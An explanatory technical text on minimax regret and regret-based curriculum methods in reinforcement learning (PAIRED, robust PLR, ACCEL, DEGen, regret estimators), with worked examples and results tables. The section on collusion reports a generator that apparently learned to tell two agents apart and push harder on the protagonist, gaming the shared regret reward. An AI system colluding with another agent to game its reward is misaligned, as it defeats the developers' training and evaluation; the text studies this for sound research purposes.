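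Maximin can even make information worthless. In Savage's example, a person is about to use a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new one costs 1 point in either case. Using the old one earns 1 point if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Suppose a free test gives the right answer 95% of the time. These are the expected results:

| Plan | Defective ladder | Sound ladder | Largest regret |
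|---|---|---|---|
| Always buy a new ladder | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Do what the test suggests | −1.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

An agent using maximin buys a new ladder whatever the test shows, because no plan can do better than −1 if the old ladder is defective, and relying on a test that might be wrong does worse. An agent using minimax regret follows the test. Savage called the maximin result absurd and maximin itself "utterly untenable for statistics".

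Dennis and colleagues observed the same problem in training. They let an adversary place the walls of a maze and rewarded it for lowering the agent's return. Nothing in this reward favoured keeping the goal reachable, and the agent learned to solve mazes no longer than those it could solve after training on random mazes. In another experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The researchers raised the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training. From then on, the adversary could make the task unsolvable, and the robot's reward stayed near zero.

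### When minimax regret guarantees success

Many tasks have a clear notion of success. For these, Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every task where success is possible, under three conditions:

- Every achievable return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and every success is worth more than every failure.
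- The range of returns within each group is smaller than the gap between the groups, S_min − F_max.
- At least one policy succeeds on every task where any policy can.

If a policy succeeds wherever possible, its regret is at most the difference between the best and worst successes on a solvable task, and at most the difference between the best and worst failures on an unsolvable one. Both differences are smaller than the gap between successes and failures. A policy that fails on a solvable task has a regret at least as large as that gap, so it can't minimise the largest regret.

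Their numerical example has five tasks. A steady policy scores 75 on every task. Five other policies each score 0 on a different task and 100 on the other four. Successful scores span 25 points, from 75 to 100, failures all score 0, and the gap between the lowest success and a failure is 75. The steady policy succeeds on every task, so all the conditions hold. Its largest regret is 25, while each of the others has a largest regret of 100, so minimax regret selects the steady policy. Maximising the average score over equally likely tasks selects one of the others, which average 80. No other task probabilities would give the steady policy the highest average, because the other five policies' mean score on each task is 80, so at least one of them always averages 80 or more.

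Maximin can fail in even simpler cases. If one policy scores 0 on each of two tasks and another scores 100 and −1, maximin selects the first policy, which never succeeds. Their largest regrets are 100 and 1, so minimising the largest regret selects the second.

Rewarding speed can easily break the second condition. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, an agent that reaches the goal at step M of at most T earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and an agent that fails earns 0. A success at the last step earns only 0.1 more than a failure, while two successes can differ by almost 0.9. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this reward if slow successes are possible.

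Suppose T is 100 and there are two mazes. A careful policy reaches the goal at step 90 in both, for a return of 0.19, which is the best possible return in the second maze. A hasty policy reaches the goal at step 10 in the first maze, for a return of 0.91, but never reaches it in the second. The careful policy's largest regret is 0.72 and the hasty policy's is 0.19, so minimax regret selects the hasty policy, even though it fails in the second maze. A smaller speed bonus fixes this. With a reward of 1 − 0.4 × M/T, successes are worth between 0.6 and 1, so the gap between failure and the slowest success is larger than the gap between the slowest and fastest successes. The largest regrets become 0.32 for the careful policy and 0.64 for the hasty one.

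If the third condition fails, for example because two tasks look the same but need opposite actions, every policy fails on some task, and a policy that minimises the largest regret has to balance one failure against another. The theorem also covers only the tasks in the set, so it doesn't show whether an agent will pursue the intended goal in other situations.

### Should an option that nobody picks matter?

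The main objection to minimax regret is that its choice between two policies can depend on a third that it doesn't select. Suppose the designer can choose only between policies A and B in the following table, and then policy C becomes available:

| Policy | Task 1 | Task 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | **2** | 6 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 3 | **4** |
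| C | 0 | 9 | – | 6 |

Without C, the rule selects A. Adding C raises the best return on task 2 from 5 to 9, which increases A's shortfall there from 2 to 6 and B's from 0 to 4. The rule now selects B, although A's and B's returns have not changed. Decision theorists call this *menu dependence*, where the menu is the set of available options.

Savage credits the objection to Herman Chernoff. He compares the switch to a customer telling the butcher that, since he has geese, she will take a duck instead of a chicken. Critics consider the switch irrational because C reveals nothing about the returns of A and B or about which task is more likely, so any good reason to prefer A still holds. Anyone who controls the list of options can also influence the choice by adding options that nobody will take.

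Menu dependence can also stop a decision maker from carrying out a plan, as it did for the student who put off studying. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, gives the example of an investor who can sell a stock immediately, after one period or after two. In the first period the price rises by 5 or falls by 7. After a rise it then gains 14 or loses 4, and after a fall it gains 11 or loses 9. At the start, the plan that minimises the largest regret is to wait, then sell if the price has fallen and hold if it has risen. But once the price has fallen, the investor can no longer sell at the original price, and drops that option from the comparison. Selling after the fall then has a largest regret of 11, in case the price recovers, while holding has a largest regret of 9, in case it falls again, so the investor holds instead of selling as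 planned.

At the start, the plan to hold after a fall looked much worse because it was still being compared with selling at the original price, and the investor might end up 16 points below that. Hayashi shows that decision makers who ignore options that are no longer open can be fully consistent over time only if their choices don't depend on the menu.

### How defenders reply

Savage accepted that minimax regret can't identify the "best" option, but replied that nobody had said it could. He defended it as a rule of thumb for cases where probabilities are too vague to use. He found it most acceptable when the largest possible regret is small compared with what other choices put at risk. He also thought menu dependence would be natural in a group whose members disagree. For example, a banquet committee about to agree on chicken might compromise on duck when it learns that goose is available.

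This defence is modest, and Savage later weakened it further. In the preface to the 1972 edition, he lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. But maximin isn't a satisfactory alternative for critics of menu dependence. Although its ranking of A and B never depends on C, Savage points out that it violates the *sure-thing principle*. This principle implies, for example, that if one policy does better than another on some tasks that might occur, and equally well on the rest, it is the better choice. Maximin can treat the two as equal because both get the same lowest score on a hopeless task.

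Hayashi makes a stronger case for menu dependence. Whether a choice is a mistake depends on what else the person could have done, so a rule meant to avoid serious mistakes should respond to the menu. In his example, someone can take any share of a bet that wins a in one state of the world and loses b in the other. If a is 9 and b is 1, a person following maximin refuses the bet, and would refuse it however small the possible loss. A person following minimax regret takes 90% of it, which limits regret to 0.9 in either state. If the stakes double, they still take 90%, so the amount they bet doubles too. Keeping the old amount would give up 9.9 points in the good state.

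The menu also has less influence than the butcher example suggests, because an added option can change how minimax regret ranks the others only if it beats all of them on some task. For instance, adding a policy that scores (0, 4) to a menu of A and B doesn't change their ranking. Puppe and Schlag turn this into an axiom, *independence of never-uniquely-best alternatives*, and show that it can single out minimax regret among rules that share several other properties. Their results require the possible payoffs in different states to overlap. Maximin satisfies a stricter requirement, that no added option affects the ranking of the others.

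Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats menu dependence as evidence that the decision maker faces *ambiguity*, which is uncertainty that a person can't reduce to a single set of probabilities. On this view, someone whose choice between A and B changes when C appears isn't necessarily making an error. They may not have a probability for each task, and so can't calculate averages to choose between A and B.

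Some rules fall between maximising the average and minimising the largest regret. Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, models a decision maker who has beliefs about likelihood and is also averse to regret. One version raises each regret to a power α, weights it by the probability of the task and selects the option with the lowest total. With α = 1 this maximises the average return, and as α grows it approaches minimax regret. If tasks 1 and 2 are equally likely and C is available, A ranks above B at α = 1, because its regrets add up to 6 instead of 7. At α = 2 the squared regrets add up to 36 for A and 25 for B, so B ranks higher. Without C, A ranks above B in both cases. A designer who wants some protection against large regrets can therefore still use probabilities, but may have to accept menu dependence.

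### Agents whose options change

The set of available policies depends on the agent's network and the environment, so it stays the same during ordinary training. It changes if a developer gives the agent a new tool or blocks an action. Suppose policy C requires internet access, and an agent that has access and follows minimax regret uses B. If the developer removes the access, the same rule selects A, even though the agent never used the internet. Safety tests of B would then provide little evidence about how the agent behaves after the restriction. An agent that maximises its average return would keep the same policy, because it wasn't going to use C.

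The same reversal can happen when the agent's options stay the same but the benchmark improves. If a stronger reference agent earns 9 points on task 2, and the designer adopts that score as the benchmark, the rule selects B instead of A.

A designer can prevent both reversals by fixing the set of policies used for comparison, as Halpern and Leung do for the student's plans. If C stays in that set, the rule selects B whether or not the agent has internet access.

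Someone must still choose which policies belong in that set, and this choice can determine which policy is selected. If the set includes an imaginary policy that scores 100 on task 2, every real policy has its largest regret on that task. Minimax regret then selects the real policy that does best on task 2, however badly it does on task 1.

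## How does PAIRED train an agent on tasks chosen for their regret?

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between policies, but a developer must first train a policy, and there are usually far too many possible tasks to train on all of them. For example, a maze with 169 cells and 50 walls has more than 10^40 possible layouts. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) trains a second learner to build the training tasks. This task generator receives a higher reward when the agent's estimated regret is higher.

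Dennis and colleagues call the general problem *unsupervised environment design* (UED). The developer supplies an environment with open parameters, and an algorithm turns it into a distribution of tasks that suits the agent's further training. In one of their examples, a robot has to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. The developer knows that the objects' positions vary but may not know how objects typically lie in a real bin, and listing every awkward arrangement by hand would take too long. A UED algorithm can also change the distribution as the agent improves, which creates a curriculum automatically.

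### Two simpler ways to choose tasks

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes UED as a game in which a teacher picks tasks to maximise some score while the agent maximises its return. Different choices of score give different UED methods.

If every task gets the same score, the teacher picks tasks at random, which is called domain randomisation. It takes little computation, but randomly placed blocks rarely line up into walls and corridors, so the agent gets little practice with anything like a real maze. The tasks also don't get harder as the agent improves.

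If the score is minus the agent's return, the teacher looks for tasks on which the agent does badly. As the maze and hopper experiments above showed, such a teacher can make the task impossible. Researchers can limit it by hand. For example, an earlier method called POET discards tasks on which the agents' rewards fall outside a range the designer has set. According to Dennis and colleagues, this wastes a lot of computation, because POET generates many tasks and tests all its agents on them before discarding most of the tasks.

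### One maze, step by step

PAIRED trains three networks: the generator; the *protagonist*, which is the agent the developer wants to use; and the *antagonist*, a second agent whose return stands in for the benchmark. In the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues, one round of training goes as follows.

1. The generator builds a maze. Its first action places the agent, its second places the goal, and each of the next 50 places a wall. A wall on an occupied cell has no effect, so the maze can have fewer than 50. The generator observes the whole grid, along with some random numbers that help it vary its designs.
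2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the finished maze several times. They see only a 5 × 5 area in front of them, so they have to explore.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's mean return.
4. All three networks learn from the result. The generator and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives minus the regret.

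Suppose the shortest route in a maze takes 20 steps, and the reward for arriving at step M is again 1 − 0.9 × M/100. In four attempts, the antagonist arrives at step 20, then at step 40, and fails twice, for returns of 0.82, 0.64, 0 and 0. The protagonist arrives once in four attempts, at step 60, for a return of 0.46. Its mean return is 0.115, so the estimated regret is 0.82 − 0.115 = 0.705. The generator receives this regret as its reward and becomes more likely to build similar mazes. A few hundred rounds later, the protagonist might reach the goal at step 25 every time, for a return of 0.775. The regret is then at most 0.045, so the generator has to build different mazes to get a high reward.

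In the example, using the antagonist's mean return instead of its best would underestimate the regret. The mean is 0.365, which would put the regret at 0.25, but the antagonist reached the true benchmark of 0.82 once. However, if a task's outcome depends on chance, the best of several attempts may owe more to luck than to skill.

The generator always trains on regret, but the protagonist could instead train on its ordinary return, since it can't affect the antagonist's return. Dennis and colleagues compared the two options and found that agents learned more complex behaviour when they trained on ordinary returns. They suspected that regret was too noisy, because it varies with the other agent's performance, which an agent can't see or control. They also worried that a negative reward on arrival would punish an agent for reaching the goal, so they spread the subtraction over the steps of the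 attempt. Their best results on new mazes nevertheless came from agents that trained on regret.

### Why the easiest unsolved maze pays best

The following table uses the same reward and assumes that the antagonist finds the shortest route whenever there is one.

| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's mean return | Reward for PAIRED's generator | Reward for a return-minimising generator |
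|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 10 steps away, both agents reach it | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 | −0.91 |
| Goal 20 steps away, protagonist fails | 0.82 | 0 | **0.82** | 0 |
| Goal 80 steps away, protagonist fails | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Goal sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PAIRED's generator gets no reward for the sealed maze because the antagonist can't solve it either. A generator that minimises the protagonist's return gets the same reward for any of the last three mazes, and the sealed one is its safest choice because the protagonist will never learn to solve it.

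Of the mazes the protagonist fails, PAIRED's generator gets the highest reward from the one with the shortest route, because the antagonist finishes it soonest. Once the protagonist learns that maze, the generator has to build one with a slightly longer route. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the "zone of proximal development", a term from educational psychology for tasks just beyond what a learner can do alone.

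The preference for easy mazes depends on the bonus for speed. If every success were worth 1 point, however long it took, the mazes with routes of 20 and 80 steps would both earn 1. The antagonist also has to be able to solve the maze. "Easy" here means quick for the antagonist to solve, and such a maze isn't always easy for the protagonist to learn.

### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Dennis and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, PAIRED gives the protagonist a minimax regret policy, meaning that no other policy has a lower maximum regret. Training must end in a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can gain by changing only its own policy, and the generator and antagonist must also be unable to gain by changing theirs together.

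The proof treats the generator and the antagonist as one player. This player picks a maze and a policy for playing it, and its payoff is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The protagonist's payoff is the same number with the sign reversed, so this is a two-player zero-sum game. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each side's equilibrium policy gives it the best possible worst case. The protagonist's worst case is the maze where it falls furthest short of the best possible play, so its equilibrium policy minimises that shortfall.

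The generator usually has to vary its mazes at equilibrium. If it always built the same maze, the protagonist would learn it perfectly, and the generator would get a higher reward from a different one.

A weaker result holds without the requirement about joint changes. In any Nash equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every task. The protagonist could always match the antagonist's score by copying its policy, so at equilibrium the antagonist can't score higher on the task the generator chooses. Since the generator chooses the task where the antagonist's advantage is largest, the antagonist can't score higher on any other task either.

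This means little if the antagonist is weak. Suppose neither agent can open locked doors, and the generator never builds a maze that requires it. If the generator alone puts the goal behind a locked door, both agents fail and the generator gets no reward. If the antagonist alone learns to use keys, it also gains nothing, because no maze requires them. The generator and antagonist would gain only by changing together. The three players can therefore be in equilibrium even though the protagonist fails every maze that requires opening a locked door.

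The theorem also doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* that when several agents learn by gradient methods at once, they aren't guaranteed to converge and often don't.

### The 2020 experiments and what came after

Dennis and colleagues tested their agents on mazes that a person had designed and that the agents had not seen in training. They trained each method five times and gave each trained agent ten attempts per maze. These are the success rates on the two hardest mazes:

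| Test maze | PAIRED | Return-minimising generator | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

On easier tests, such as a grid with an unusual number of scattered blocks, domain randomisation also did well. PAIRED's advantage grew with the difficulty of the maze. During training, its generator started with short routes and few walls, then gradually lengthened the routes and added walls. Only PAIRED's agents went on to solve longer and longer mazes.

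In the hopping-robot experiment, PAIRED's generator could also push at full strength, but it kept the task solvable. When the researchers changed the robot's mass and friction, the PAIRED agent performed better than an agent trained against a return-minimising generator.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, domain randomisation solves 51% of attempts at Labyrinth, and PAIRED does about as well as it on ordinary mazes. The two papers used different code and training settings, including 256 parallel copies of the environment instead of 30, so comparing them doesn't show why domain randomisation improved so much. PAIRED also took 23.5 hours per run, compared with about 11 for domain randomisation.

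Most recent work uses *replay methods*, which generate random tasks and train the agent repeatedly on those with the highest estimated regret. These methods took six or seven hours per run in the same experiments and have generally beaten learned generators.

### Where the training breaks down

One problem is that the antagonist can stop improving, as happened with the locked doors above. In the 2026 experiments, PAIRED's agents did extremely badly on test mazes that required a key. The researchers attribute this to the antagonist training on the same mazes as the protagonist, so an obstacle that is new to one is usually new to both. The generator then gets no reward for a maze that needs the key, so it doesn't build more of them.

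The generator also gets very little feedback. It makes 52 placements and then receives a single reward, which doesn't show which walls mattered. Many of the walls may be in places neither agent visited. The reward for the same maze changes each time because both agents are still learning. Early in training, when both agents fail at almost everything, the reward is close to zero whatever the generator builds.

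The way a generator builds its tasks can make this better or worse. Dennis and colleagues also tried a generator that filled the grid cell by cell. Its agents solved mazes with an average route of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version they adopted. They suspected that an untrained generator of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, which are useless for training. They advise using a design in which even a generator acting at random often produces a solvable task.

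*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) documents two more failures. The first is a loss of variety in the generator's choices. The generator's *entropy*, which measures how widely it spreads those choices, collapsed before training ended. In an experiment that allowed up to 60 walls per maze, the generator's mazes became emptier as training went on, and the agents did poorly on the test mazes.

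The second failure occurred in a car-racing game in which the generator draws a track by placing 12 control points. The protagonist fell behind the antagonist early and never caught up. After about 2 million steps, the tracks became much simpler, and after 5 million the protagonist still couldn't drive round simple circular tracks that the antagonist handled easily. This follows from the generator's reward, which is highest for the easiest track that the protagonist fails. If the protagonist never learns that track, the generator keeps getting the highest reward for producing it.

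Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) object in *PACE* that regret measures how much an agent could improve in theory, so PAIRED tends to choose tasks beyond what the agent can currently learn. Dennis and colleagues argue that PAIRED favours the easiest task the agent fails. Both can be right, since the circular tracks were about as easy as tracks get and the protagonist still learned nothing from them.

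### Collusion between the generator and the antagonist

PAIRED needs the generator and the antagonist to cooperate, so it gives them the same reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, describes a case in which this cooperation defeated the purpose of the training. Dennis and colleagues were trying to use PAIRED on a simulated robot, with a generator that disturbed the robot during an attempt by changing the resistance of a joint. Training failed because the generator appeared to distinguish between the two agents and used noticeably stronger forces on the protagonist than on the antagonist.

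Suppose the antagonist earns 10 points against very weak forces, while the protagonist earns 0 against forces that no robot could withstand. The measured regret is 10. If both had faced the weak forces, both might have earned 10, and if both had faced the strong ones, both would have earned 0, so the true regret could be zero in either case. The generator and antagonist get the highest possible reward, and the protagonist learns nothing, just as it would with a generator that minimises its return.

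The researchers never fully established how the generator distinguished the agents. The agents may have developed different habits, so that the robot's position and movement showed which one was controlling it. The generator could then have pushed harder in situations typical of the protagonist. The antagonist might also have learned to return to situations that the generator could recognise.

This kind of collusion requires a generator that can still change the task after the attempt has started. In the maze experiments, the generator finished the maze before either agent entered it. The published hopper experiment also ruled out collusion because the generator observed only the time step and both agents received the same forces. But a generator that observes only the time step can't react to what the robot is doing, so it can't time a push for the moment the robot loses its balance.

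### Repairing PAIRED

Mediratta and colleagues tried three changes. The first gave the generator and both agents an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping their choices varied. The second was *behavioural cloning*, which trains the protagonist to choose actions with probabilities similar to the antagonist's. The antagonist can usually solve the tasks that the protagonist fails, so it can serve as a demonstrator. The third replaced the learned generator with an evolutionary search that makes random edits to tasks and keeps those with high regret.

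They tested the first two changes on 12 mazes after training on sparse ones with at most 25 walls:

| Training method | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with cloning | 18% |
| PAIRED with the entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Robust PLR, a replay method | 64% |

Cloning alone did not help, but it did when the generator also produced varied mazes. The difference between the last two rows is within the margin of error. With up to 60 walls, however, the entropy bonus worked better alone than with cloning. In the racing game, the best version combined the bonus with cloning in both directions, so that each agent also learned from the other. This version beat robust PLR on tracks modelled on real Formula 1 circuits. The right amount of cloning therefore seems to depend on whether the protagonist has fallen behind. The evolutionary search did worse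 than the entropy bonus in the mazes. With a simulated two-legged walker, it improved on PAIRED but not on ACCEL, a replay method that also edits its tasks.

Gur and colleagues changed how regret is calculated. They trained agents to fill in forms on websites, for example to book a flight for a given date. The generator assembled each site from 40 building blocks, such as text boxes, menus and navigation bars. The original PAIRED learned nothing on this task, partly because the two agents' returns were so similar early in training that the regret was close to zero.

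Their version, Flexible PAIRED, has no fixed antagonist. Whichever agent does better on a site counts as the antagonist, and the generator's reward is the higher return minus the average of the two. If one agent earns 0.8 and the other 0.2, the generator receives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, whichever agent is ahead. The original formula would give it −0.6 if the protagonist were ahead. If success is worth 1 point and failure 0, and each agent independently solves a site with probability p, the expected reward is p(1 − p). This is the *learnability* score that *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses to select tasks, and it is highest for tasks the agents solve half the time.

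On a page with many links and only one correct button, both agents collect similar small penalties, so even the flexible formula gives almost no signal. Gur and colleagues therefore added a budget term, which encourages the generator to use fewer building blocks while the better agent's reward is negative and more once it is positive. With both changes, agents completed more than 80% of tasks at the easiest of four difficulty levels, on sites they had never seen.

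Flexible PAIRED did worse than the original when Dennis and colleagues tried it in their mazes. They blamed the loss of coordination, since a generator can't cooperate with an antagonist that keeps changing. The formula also doesn't help with locked doors, because the generator still earns zero for a task that both agents fail.

### Building the maze while the agent explores it

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* proposes *Dynamic Environment Generation* (DEGen), which tackles the lack of feedback by changing when the generator acts. The maze starts blank. The generator fills each cell the agent can initially see with a wall, an empty space, the goal, a key or a door. After each step the agent takes, the generator fills in any newly revealed cells.

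The generator can now receive a reward after each addition, based on what the agent does next, instead of a single reward for the whole maze. It doesn't place walls that the agent never sees, so these no longer add noise to the reward. The mazes also vary more because they depend on where the agent goes.

This wouldn't work with PAIRED's antagonist, since two agents that turned in different directions would end up in different mazes. DEGen instead estimates regret from a single agent's attempts, using a new score called *maximised negative advantage* (MNA). Roughly, the score is high when the agent earns less reward than was possible according to its own value estimates. A maze the agent has never solved scores zero, which discourages impossible mazes.

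The researchers trained agents on mazes of different sizes and tested them on hand-designed mazes. In the last three rows, the agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door. The replay methods used the same MNA score.

| Training mazes | DEGen | Best replay method |
|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13, no key needed | 96% | 92% |
| 13 × 13 with key and door | 93% | 90% |
| 17 × 17 with key and door | 78% | 77% |
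| 21 × 21 with key and door | 80% | 43% |

The gap is small until the mazes get large. Replay methods rely on random mazes, and in a large random maze the locked door rarely blocks the only route to the goal, while DEGen's generator can learn to place the door so that it does.

Both parts of the method were necessary. A generator that used the same score but built the whole maze in advance reached 34% in the first row, compared with 76% for domain randomisation. With older regret scores, DEGen did no better than domain randomisation and usually did worse.

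DEGen took almost 26 hours per run, roughly four times as long as the replay methods. The table compares agents after the same number of training updates, so the replay methods could have done about four times as many updates in the time DEGen took. That probably makes them the better choice for the smaller mazes, but it is unclear whether extra training would close the gap at 21 × 21. DEGen also had no clear advantage in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where it solved 49% of test levels and the best replay method solved 51%.

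DEGen is also limited because it must determine which parts of the task the agent is about to see. This is simple when the agent sees a square patch of a grid, but much harder with a robot's camera or a 3D game. The researchers suggest that a *world model*, a network that generates the agent's observations directly, could avoid this problem.

### Generators that do without an antagonist

Some newer methods reward the generator for the agent's progress instead of its regret. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) test the agent on a fixed set of tasks before and after each period of training. The generator receives the results and is rewarded for the total improvement, minus a penalty if the improvement is uneven. Gains of 0.1 on each of three tasks earn a higher reward than a gain of 0.5 on one and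 losses of 0.1 on the other two, although both add up to 0.3. Each reward requires a full period of training, which takes a lot of computation, so the method also trains the generator on simulated learning histories.

PACE, the method of Yuan and colleagues, also drops the learned generator. It makes a trial update to the agent's network on a random task, measures the distance the network's parameters move, then discards the update. For a small step in the direction that most improves the agent's return, the improvement is roughly proportional to the square of this distance, so a large distance suggests a useful task. Agents trained on such tasks scored 0.964 on test mazes, averaged over the middle half of the results, compared with 0.808 for the strongest alternative. That alternative was not DEGen, and the link between parameter change and improvement holds only under idealised conditions.

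Regret can also be used when a language model generates the environments. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to write environments as computer programs and to solve them. The model also writes a hint for each environment, and its reward as designer is how much better it performs with the hint than without it. The model with the hint replaces the antagonist, so there is no second agent to train. An impossible environment gives the designer no reward, as in PAIRED, but neither does a solvable one if the hint is too weak to help.

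## What happens when the best achievable score has to be estimated?

Suppose a task gives the agent 1 point or 0 points based on a coin toss, whatever the agent does. Every policy has an expected return of 0.5, so no policy has any regret. A designer who doesn't know this might use the best return seen so far as the benchmark. After ten attempts, that best return is almost certainly 1 while the agent's average is about 0.5, so the estimated regret is about 0.5.

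Now suppose a maze pays 1 point at the exit, and the agent has never reached it. If a route exists, the agent's regret is 1. But its best and average returns so far are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0. A designer who picks training tasks by this estimate would choose the coin toss over the maze, even though the agent can learn nothing from the coin toss.

PAIRED estimates the best achievable score with a second agent, while most newer methods estimate it from the agent's own attempts. Because the estimate determines which tasks the agent practises, its errors don't cancel over an attempt, as many errors in estimated values do with per-step shaping.

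### Keeping the tasks with the highest scores

*Prioritised Level Replay* (PLR) draws random tasks, scores each one after the agent has played it, and keeps the highest-scoring tasks in a buffer. Each round of training uses either a new random task or one from the buffer. PLR replays high-scoring tasks most often. It also returns to tasks it hasn't used for a while, because their scores came from an older version of the agent.

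The original PLR trained the agent on new random tasks as well as replayed ones. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can move the agent away from a minimax regret policy and towards one that does well on typical random tasks. If the agent trains on replayed tasks with probability q and on random ones otherwise, its largest regret at equilibrium exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most 2(1 − q) times the range of possible returns. When q = 0.5, this margin is the whole range, so the result guarantees nothing.

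*Robust PLR* removes the margin by using new tasks only for scoring and training the agent only on replayed ones, which means the agent learns from less data. In a car-racing game, robust PLR trained on half as many attempts as PLR but did significantly better on 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. In mazes, it produced an agent that roughly followed the right-hand wall, a strategy that works in many layouts.

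The guarantee assumes that training reaches an equilibrium and that the buffer ranks tasks by their true regret. In practice, robust PLR has to estimate regret, and it can only find tasks that the random generator produces.

To get around the second limit, *ACCEL* makes small random changes to tasks already in the buffer. For example, in the Sokoban experiments of *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, one possible edit added or removed a box along with its storage place. An edited task that scores well can enter the buffer and be edited again, so difficulty can build up over many small steps.

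These methods usually sample tasks by rank or take the top few, so only the order of the scores matters. Halving every regret estimate leaves the curriculum unchanged, but an estimator that is right on average can still ruin it by overrating the wrong tasks.

### From an exact solver to the agent's own predictions

For a maze with a known map, a program can search for the shortest route and calculate the best possible return. The designer then only has to estimate the agent's average return over several attempts, so the remaining error comes from chance. If the agent's true success rate is 50%, an estimate from ten attempts has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. But this method requires a complete description of the task and a search that finishes in reasonable time, which rules out most complex tasks.

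Some estimators need little extra computation because they use the agent's *value function*, which many training algorithms already learn. The value function predicts the return the agent will collect from its current position onwards. Below, V(t) is the prediction at step t and r(t) is the reward for that step.

*Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) compares each prediction with R_max, the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the task:

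MaxMC = average over t of [R_max − V(t)]

This estimate requires storing R_max, the agent's best return so far, for every task in the buffer, and the agent needs enough attempts for R_max to get close to the best achievable return. R_max is too low when the agent has never played the task well, and too high when the agent got lucky. The formula also works only when the reward comes at the end. Suppose R_max is 10 and an agent on course to match it has already collected 6 points. The agent correctly predicts 4 more, but the formula gives a gap of 6 instead of 0. Jiang and colleagues avoid this in the racing game by using only the prediction at the start.

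*Positive value loss* (PVL) doesn't need a record of past returns. It starts from the agent's surprise at each step, which is how much better things went than predicted:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

PVL = average over t of max(0, δ(t) + γλδ(t + 1) + (γλ)²δ(t + 2) + …)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later surprises count. When γ and λ are both 1, the sum is the return from step t onwards minus the predicted return. PVL counts this difference only when it is positive. For a predicted return of 0.6, PVL adds 0.4 if the agent earns 1 and nothing if the agent earns 0. The score therefore rises when the agent does better than expected, which is odd because PVL is meant to measure how far the agent fell short of the best achievable score.

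*Maximised negative advantage* (MNA), the score DEGen uses, measures the opposite surprise, when an agent does worse than it predicted. Suppose an agent predicts a return of 0.6 at the start of a maze and 0.9 at a junction, then takes a wrong turn and fails. If both predictions were right and the maze has no randomness, the agent could have walked to the same junction and expected 0.9 from there. Its regret at the start was therefore at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

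The full formula applies this reasoning from every step t and looks n steps ahead:

B(t, n) = the largest of V(t), r(t) + γV(t + 1), …, r(t) + … + γⁿV(t + n)

G(t, n) = B(t, n) − [r(t) + … + γⁿV(t + n)]

B estimates the benchmark, and the term in square brackets estimates the agent's own return. MNA combines the values of G for different n, with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ, and averages the result over the attempt. Looking further ahead relies less on a possibly biased prediction of the agent's own return, but makes the estimate noisier. It also makes B more likely to include an overly optimistic prediction.

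An impossible maze could score highly if the agent kept expecting to succeed, so MNA adds a rule that a task the agent has never solved scores zero. This rule also removes solvable mazes that the agent hasn't solved yet.

### How a poor prediction affects each score

A simplified case shows what can go wrong. Suppose all mazes look alike to the agent, so it always predicts a return of 0.6. Success earns 1 point, every maze has a reachable exit, and γ and λ are 1. Once the agent has solved a maze, MaxMC is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If p is the success rate, PVL averages 0.4p because it counts only successes, and MNA averages 0.6(1 − p) because it counts only failures.

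| Agent's success rate | True regret | MaxMC | PVL | MNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

PVL ranks the mazes in exactly the wrong order. MaxMC gives the same score to a maze that the agent has mastered and one that it solves a tenth of the time. MNA ranks the mazes correctly except for the unsolved one, because its extra rule changes that maze's score from 0.6 to 0.

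If the agent instead predicted its true success rate, p, in each maze, MaxMC would equal the true regret, 1 − p. PVL and MNA would both average p(1 − p), which is highest for mazes solved half the time. Much of the error in the regret estimates therefore comes from the agent's predictions. An agent that sees only a few squares of a maze often can't know whether the maze is easy or hard, so its predictions will tend towards an average.

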